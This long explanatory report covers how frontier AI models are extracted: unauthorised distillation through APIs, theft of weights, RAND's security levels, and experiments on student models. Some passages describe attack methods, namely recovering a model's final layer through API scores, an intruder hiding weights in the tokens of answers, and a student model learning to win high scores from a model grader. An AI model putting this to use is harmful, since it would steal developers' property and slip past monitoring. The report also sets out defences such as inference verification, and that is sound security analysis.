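# Foreign extraction of frontier AI models and the limits of access restrictions

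## What can be taken from a frontier model, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend very large sums on training one, then sell its use while keeping the model itself on computers they control. In early 2026 all three reported that outsiders were questioning their models on a large scale to train competing ones. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that the White House issued a memorandum in April accusing Chinese entities of running such campaigns. Security researchers had been warning for longer that an intruder could copy a model outright. The two routes give an outsider different things at different cost, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against the other. People also disagree about how far the questioning is wrong, since training one model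 on the output of another is common throughout the industry.

### One request to a model

A developer at an online shop might use a frontier model to find out why the shop's checkout program sometimes charges a customer twice. Her software would send the code through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider's computers would then split the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, puts the ratio at about four tokens to three English words. Most providers charge by the token.

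The model that receives the request is a file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts the weights, using many examples, until the model performs better. To answer the developer, the provider's machines combine her tokens with the weights and compute a reply one token at a time. Many current models first produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Here the model might list four possible causes of the double charge, test each against the code and discard three. The developer probably never sees this trace, because companies typically hide the full version from users, according to *Issue Brief* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. She gets the corrected code and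 a short explanation. Her request and its answer make one exchange, the unit companies use to count extraction.

At no point in this does she receive any of the weights.

### The weights, the design and the answers

An outsider might still want the weights. Security specialists use "exfiltration" to mean taking weights or other protected material out of the owner's systems without permission. RAND considers the weights the most important asset because they are the end product of expensive computing power, data and research. It cites published estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand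 tokens, and a capable thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A thief who has a model's weights could use it to repair code all day without an account or a bill, and the developer would have no record of the requests. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, adds that the holder can modify the model and build on it. Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that a leading model's file is several terabytes, which makes theft awkward but possible. Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are published, there is nothing left to gain from guarding a particular copy.

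An outsider may learn something about the model file without obtaining all of it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API access was enough to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for under $20. The researchers also recovered the exact width of a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Width is the number of values a model carries for each token from one layer to the next, and it tends to rise with the model's total size. The researchers had warned the companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

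Restricted APIs still reveal a model's approximate dimensions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a new method on 32 open models, whose true dimensions are public. They estimated width with an average error of 23 per cent and got it exactly right in four cases. For models above three billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight), their estimates of total size and number of layers were off by about 53 per cent on average, even with the correct width. The work used more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. A competitor could use such estimates to guess what a rival's model costs to run, but could not run the model from them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge that recovering all the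 parameters of a model with billions of them remains impractical.

The model's behaviour, as recorded in its answers, can also be taken. Suppose somebody keeps the exchange about the checkout program, gathers a few hundred thousand more like it, and trains another model on them until its answers come close to the recorded ones. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. It requires no access to the teacher's weights. If the collector also obtains the reasoning trace, the student can imitate the search for the fault as well as the repair, which is why the Frontier Model Forum counts traces among the prime targets. Sokhansanj notes that developers also use frontier models to judge a weaker model's attempts and then train the weaker model on those judgments.

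The collector ends up with training data, which is much less than a model. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development but cannot extract a whole model. According to the Forum, the result depends on how many outputs the collector obtains and how much computing power is available for training on them. So the collector still needs chips, engineers and usually a decent model to start from. The Forum worries that a student model can acquire the teacher's skill at code or chemistry without the safety measures that the teacher's developer built around that skill. How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Toner thinks it gives them at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

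Companies also guard the know-how behind a model, which rules on access to the model do little to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such methods can often be explained in a conversation, and employees who know them take that knowledge with them when they leave. Stolen weights can also reveal some of these methods, so whoever steals them gains slightly more than the model itself.

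### When distillation is unauthorised

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. Google researchers described it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Toner notes that Google now distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster, cheaper option. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed of the companies' complaints, concedes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Sokhansanj quotes him as adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Three US security agencies also recognised the technique as legitimate and useful in their September 2026 advisory against Chinese distillation campaigns, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA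 warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

So the objection has to rest on the circumstances. Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or evades its access rules. The companies tend to call it a "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation", labels that already imply wrongdoing. Three circumstances recur in their complaints.

- The distiller breaks the contract. Providers' terms commonly forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing model.
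- The distiller lies about who it is, with invented customers or misused credentials. Anthropic's complaint of February 2026 alleged some 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- The distiller gets round a regional block. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, its model, in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

These differ in legal weight. On Sokhansanj's reading of American law, a breach of terms is a weak basis for alleging theft, because theft would then include any customer's breach of any term of service. He also doubts that copyright protects a model's answers, or that trade secret law covers what any account holder can obtain. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, a breach of terms has generally not been enough for liability under the federal computer crime statute either. But he thinks that using false accounts, or trying to get back in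 after a provider has cut off access, could bring civil or even criminal liability. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, makes the related complaint that Anthropic's account conflates distillation with the hacking and identity spoofing that often accompany its illicit uses.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung's study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the American companies' clauses practically unenforceable. The scholar proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, whether or not the owners agree.

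Harmless distillation can also be hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum defines distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. A university group that trains a small model on a commercial model's answers meets neither condition, yet Toner reports that most people consider this legitimate as long as the small model does not compete with the provider. The online shop would be in a similar position if it saved its exchanges to train a small checker for its own payment code.

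### Who would want what

Rival companies have the most obvious use for a frontier model's answers. They already have engineers and models, they want to catch up quickly, and an API supplies what they lack without a break-in. Stolen weights would give them more, but at far greater legal risk, and they would have to explain where their new product came from.

For a state's intelligence or military service, the order is probably reversed. Such a service can run stolen weights in secret, with no supplier to monitor or refuse it, and does not need to sell anything. It may also be able to steal them. RAND ranks attackers in five classes by capacity. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes these as ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to highly resourced state operations. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.) Operations of the top class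 are rare, but their teams can spend months on research tailored to one target. States can also distil models. Cheung describes a published paper in which members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code almost as well. The paper is evidence of interest, but it covers an old model and a mild task, and does not establish that the unit uses the result. Cheung also argues that Chinese policy removes the separation between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment, in which case the military could benefit from whatever a company gains. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the argument, makes it too.

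Criminals who want something to sell will find access to a model easier to sell than the model itself, a file of several terabytes that needs costly machines to run. A thief who obtains a customer's API credentials can use the model at the customer's expense or pass the credentials on. Demand for access also supports proxy resellers, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", which resell access to a model and hide who is using it. According to Anthropic, these services run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of those customers presumably only want help with their own code in a country where the provider does not sell, and the reseller has no need to distinguish them from clients who are training a model.

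### Where access can be restricted

Restrictions on access operate at four layers: account, traffic, output and law. At the account layer, a provider decides who may buy by blocking regions or verifying customers' identities, known as a know-your-customer check. At the traffic layer, it monitors what accounts send and sets rate limits, which cap how much one account may request in a given time. At the output layer, it can hide the reasoning trace, alter answers to make them poorer training material, or plant a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that may later appear in a model trained on them. The legal layer includes the provider's contract and the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The law can also reach people inside the United States, because American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national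 there as a "deemed export". A commentary in Just Security proposes that Washington use the Entity List and sanctions in stages against Chinese distillers, arguing that the companies' technical defences have proved insufficient.

These layers have to protect weights and answers in different ways. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require reading the full file, so a company can keep the weights behind interfaces that resist copying and still run its business. It cannot withhold the answers, because it sells them. The shop's developer has to receive the corrected code, and she can then keep it, as a distiller can. A single request also reveals little about the customer's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every distillation method it lists also has harmless uses, and Anthropic says that a typical distiller's prompt may look benign until variations of it arrive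 tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider therefore has to judge customers by pattern and volume, but Toner warns that many measures that would catch distillers are likely to flag legitimate business too. For example, a shop that tests its checkout program by sending thousands of nearly identical requests overnight could easily be mistaken for a distiller.

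## Theft of the weights: security assessments, known cases and API leaks

A company can sell a model's answers while keeping its weights private, so the weights should be easier to protect than the answers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies succeed, because companies publish little about their security and a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Most public discussion therefore relies on a security scale that RAND drew up in 2024.

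### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors at RAND and a security company, draws on published research and interviews with experts. It lists 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, including stealing an employee's password, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's software and entering the building. It also estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker and describes five security levels, each meant to stop one class and all those below it.

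| Class of attacker | Effort behind one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 |
| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | 3 |
| Leading state services, on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
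| The most capable states, on a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 |

The feasibility estimates are expert judgements, not the results of trial attacks, and the budgets are order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, the table shows why theft might appeal to a state, since a routine operation would cost about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. Between levels 3 and 4, the expected attacker changes from a criminal group to an intelligence service, which can intercept communications, place agents and rely on legal protection in its own country.

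A company's security level depends on the worst-defended of the 38 routes. Excellent encryption does little good if a contractor can walk out with a disk. RAND therefore recommended gathering all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

### The level companies have reached

Anthropic has published more about protecting model weights than most developers. Since May 2025 it has applied its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to its strongest models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the standard as protection against most attackers without state backing, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

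Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as insiders of any skill level who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3. Until then, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the only insiders it excluded by name were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. RAND places insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, so a company that excludes many of its insiders can hardly claim to meet all of RAND's level 3.

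Anthropic went further in its next risk report, in August 2026, writing that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The company again listed ten security controls but redacted its caveats on six, without identifying which six.

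In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a similar outside assessment. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

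An assessor without access may well get the exact security level wrong, in either direction. The more important finding is that a capable state could probably get in. Anthropic concedes this about itself, so in its case the finding does not depend on the assessors. The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and rests largely on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

Stronger protection could slow the development of models. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the measures Rosen says this would require: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments under extreme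 security rules and was running ordinary work in them to measure the lost productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that answer requests into isolated environments soon, but had put off the matching physical security. It has given itself until July 2027 to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of improvements.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and should have to. RAND has studied how such a duty works in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It found that a regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Verification is missing for AI companies. As long as outside assessors cannot see a company's systems, the company can dispute any security level they assign, and the public cannot tell who is right.

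### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no foreign theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the owner might not know. The case for tighter security therefore rests on assessments of what attackers could do and on thefts of things other than weights.

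The best documented of those thefts was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts the evidence from his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to prosecutors, he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

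Ding did not take model weights. The US Justice Department described the stolen secrets as the design of the chips and of the software that joins thousands of them into a machine for training and running models.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August, a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some later accounts still give the original verdict. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found this insufficient to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's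 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities in response to Ding's conviction, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). They are Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. The State Department accuses them of taking part in the theft, supporting it or profiting from it. Given the ruling, the Ding case is strong evidence that an employee can take valuable secrets over many months, but weak evidence that a foreign state directed him. He did apply to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai city government, so he evidently hoped for official support.

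The case also illustrates why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat know-how as a separate problem. They count 44 ways it can leak, some as simple as glancing at a screen. Two thousand pages of text amount to a few megabytes, too little to trigger an alarm set for a file of several terabytes.

The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

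People who had received model weights legitimately have leaked them. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee at one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither case involved a break-in or a known foreign buyer.

In a more recent incident, in April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors did not access any weights.

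### Slowing the file on its way out

The size of the weights file helps the defender because a large file takes longer to send out. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has weights that fill one terabyte, or a million megabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to send them out. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 12 days. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles both times.

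| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | about 28 hours | about 56 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | about 12 days | about 23 days |

At the higher rate, a theft could start and finish over a weekend, before staff returned to work, but at the lower rate it would have to go unnoticed for more than a week of ordinary monitoring.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. In February 2026 it still put them first among its ten controls, and claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. A low limit is practical because text takes up little data. A token of English is about four bytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second.

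The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and slowing a transfer helps only if somebody is watching the traffic. A growing company also has to send its weights to new data centres, so it needs exceptions, and a thief will look for them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that protection will become harder partly because the company's computing is spread across providers with uneven security.

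An intruder who cannot send the weights out openly might try to hide them in the model's answers, which have to leave the server anyway. For each token of an answer, the model assigns probabilities to many candidates, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. An intruder who controls the server could instead choose among the plausible tokens so that the choices encode pieces of the weights. Customers would still see sensible answers, and an accomplice among them could decode the hidden data. Hiding data inside innocent-looking material is called steganography.

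In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Roy Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence that checks inference, the computation that turns a request into an answer. A trusted machine repeats some of the requests with the same weights and random numbers, and if the server is honest, the tokens should be nearly the same. Chips do not always round numbers identically, so the researchers measured how large the resulting differences normally are in order to detect larger ones.

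The method was tested on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. This slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a provider sent out 250,000 tokens a second and an intruder hid two bits in each, one terabyte would take about 185 days to leak. If the factor of 200 held for a frontier model, the same leak would take about a century.

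The guarantee holds only if the intruder does not also control the checking machine, and if the provider knows which random numbers the server should have used. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), uses statistical tests that remain valid however often a monitor checks the accumulating evidence, which suits a service that runs continuously.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. This shows that a provider can run such checks at scale. Anthropic has not published a test of the prototype against a determined intruder, so its effectiveness against one is unknown.

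### What an API gave away in 2024

An outsider can obtain some of a model's weights without breaking in. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models through ordinary API access. The attack worked because the final layer turns a model's internal vector into a much longer list of token scores, and those scores carry information about the layer's weights.

Babbage, the larger of the two models, represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The final layer turns the list into a score for every token in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Because every score is a mixture of the same 2,048 numbers, someone who collects many complete lists of scores will find that after the first 2,048, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens gives the width, and the pattern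 of the combinations gives the final layer itself, though the researchers could not tell which of many mathematically equivalent versions the company uses.

The same reasoning gave a width of 1,024 for ada, the smaller of the two models. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, would cost under $2,000, compared with less than $20 for the two small models.

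The method needed more detail from the APIs than most customers use. The APIs reported the probabilities of some tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features revealed the full list of scores. OpenAI's change to its API stopped customers from combining them this way. The researchers also considered other defences, such as adding noise to the reported numbers and limiting how often a customer may adjust scores. Each makes the API a little less useful to honest developers, as do most restrictions on output.

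The final layer is only a small part of a model. In a trillion-parameter model with an assumed width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it would hold 3.2 billion numbers, about a third of one per cent of the total. The argument does not extend to the earlier layers, because they transform their numbers in ways that are not simple mixtures. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but thought the result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model of this kind, and because later work might get further. The later method of Ellis and colleagues yields only rough dimensions. On this evidence, an outsider who wants the full weights still has to get them from inside the developer.

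### Insiders and open weights

Some employees need access to the weights to train the model, repair it and install it on new machines. Companies can make this access rare and easy to notice. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each request for the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. Such measures work best against one dishonest employee or a hacker with one employee's password. They are weaker when two people collude, or when someone with a genuine reason to work with the weights asks for access and a colleague approves the request as routine. Limits on outgoing data help in these cases because they also apply to trusted staff, but insiders are the most likely to know the exceptions.

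Open-weight models also limit what protecting weights can achieve, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one anybody can download. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) cites researchers who think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. The site ai.rud.is already considers GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though it offers no measurements. Once developers publish models that good, neither tighter security nor export controls on weights can keep the same abilities from anyone. A state can also train its own model. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. Protecting American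 weights would keep such a programme from copying them but would not stop it.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it more expensive to get a model's help without its safeguards. A company that tightened its API but left the security of its weights at level 3 could push its most capable adversaries towards theft. For a commercial rival, though, collecting the model's answers remains much cheaper than stealing its weights.

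## Experiments on how much a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

Researchers can measure how much a student model learns from a teacher's answers by training the student on a known set of answers and testing it before and after. Results since 2023 differ widely, mainly because the experiments used different answers and started from different students.

### From prompts to a trained student

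Distillation through an API involves choosing prompts, collecting the teacher's answers, filtering them and training the student on what remains. To teach a student model to repair code, a distiller would start with thousands of faulty programs. For mathematical reasoning, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources in *s1*, more than half of them from one collection of maths problems. The teacher can also write the prompts. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) began with ten questions about facts in Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them.

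The distiller then sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply, along with the reasoning trace if the provider shows it. Muennighoff's team could collect traces from a Google Gemini model because Google's API returned them. Distillers can also get some answers without an account. Gudibande's team took about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from a website where users had posted them. Restricting access to a model cannot stop distillers from using text that customers have already published.

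Filtering can shrink the collection drastically. Muennighoff's team removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two models could answer. They drew 1,000 examples from the remaining 24,496, covering 50 subject areas and favouring long traces. They did not remove wrong answers, and only 53.6 per cent of the final set were correct. A distiller can filter code more strictly, because running a program's tests shows whether a repair works.

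The last step, fine-tuning, continues the training of an existing model on the chosen examples. The student assigns a probability to each answer that the teacher gave, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

Loss = −E[log p_student(answer | prompt)]

Here E is the average over the prompts and over answers drawn from the teacher. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the loss has one term for each token. Suppose the teacher's repair of the checkout program continues with the word "lock", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2. The term for that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the term falls to about 0.2.

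Classical distillation gives the student more information per example than text alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trained the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities. At the same point in the repair, the teacher might give "lock" 0.6 and "transaction" 0.3, and a classical student would learn from both numbers at once. Someone who has only text sees one word drawn from the list. Over many answers to the same prompt, both methods train the student toward the same probabilities, but training on text alone takes far more answers.

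Hinton's team showed that a student model can learn a lot from the probabilities its teacher assigns to all the possible answers. On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from a large network that made 67. The team then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's resulting bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6 per cent of them. It had learned the digit only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave it on images of other digits. Commercial APIs generally withhold the full list of probabilities, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, so most distillers have to work with text.

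### The teacher as examiner and author of tasks

Besides supplying answers, a teacher can grade the student's own attempts at a task. The distiller can fine-tune the student on the attempts with good grades, or use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A grade may be a single word, so grading requires much less output from the teacher than writing full solutions, although each request must include the student's attempt.

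A smaller model can also be trained to do the grading. *SWE-Critix* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on written judgements of successful and failed coding attempts, which took about 15 hours on 128 Huawei chips. A distiller with such a grader no longer has to pay a frontier provider for every grade.

A teacher can also write the tasks for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model of that name on such tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards whatever the four had in common. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every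 score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Good tasks therefore have to be hard but not too hard for the particular student, and they need a reliable check. DeepSeek's researchers say that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power are the key to the method. A frontier model could supply the questions and the check by writing programming problems together with their tests.

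Rewards that come from another model are riskier, because the student may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the task well. DeepSeek saw these rewards rise while performance on programming contests fell. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage.

### Style in 2023, reasoning since 2025

The early evidence favoured the sceptics. Gudibande's team fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style, including its use of lists. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model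 also did so 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the fine-tuned student.

Narrow imitation worked much better. On a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training, 15 after training on general conversations and 27 after training on the 6,000 questions that resembled the test. ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow set closed almost two thirds of the original gap. The team noted that it had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher as a grader.

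Two years later, Muennighoff's team taught a student model a general skill with 1,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 26.7 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. After 26 minutes of fine-tuning on 16 chips, it scored 50 per cent, and 56.7 per cent when the researchers made it reason for longer. Its teacher, a Gemini model, scored 60 per cent.

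The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool brought the student to only 36.7 per cent. Training on all 59,000 brought it to 53.3 per cent but took 394 chip-hours, compared with seven for 1,000 examples. The results for the full pool and the chosen 1,000 differed by one question out of 30, well within chance. If a distiller needs so few exchanges, a rate limit would hardly slow it down.

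Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already seen much reasoning in its original training and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. The many wrong answers in the set fit this view, since a student learning facts from them should have performed worse. Google's model was not essential either. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and Muennighoff's team describes that version as better.

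DeepSeek ran the experiment on a larger scale. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
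|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

At this size, distillation clearly beat training without a teacher. The smallest student did far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics but far worse at science and programming. The case for a teacher is weaker for larger models. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score of its 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The same method had failed on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. A company with a large base model may therefore be able to develop reasoning without a teacher, and would use one mainly to save time.

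*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On primary-school word problems, its score rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4 per cent. On harder problems, the best score was 16.3 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent from final answers alone. The untrained model probably scored so low partly because it did not answer in the expected form, in which case the gain on primary-school problems overstates the improvement in its mathematical ability. Tests of output controls are needed to measure how much a student can still learn when the provider hides the reasoning.

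### The student's own capacity

Gudibande's team found that a better base model improved results more than additional ChatGPT text did, and later work supports this. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than its teacher no matter how the researchers changed the training data or the length of training, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the same teacher.

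Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this systematically at Apple. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on ordinary text to within about 1 per cent. Simplified, it is:

Student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g grows as the teacher improves, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. A larger student, or one with more training text, comes closer to its teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, so beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. A weak student might therefore learn more from a middling model than from the newest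 frontier model.

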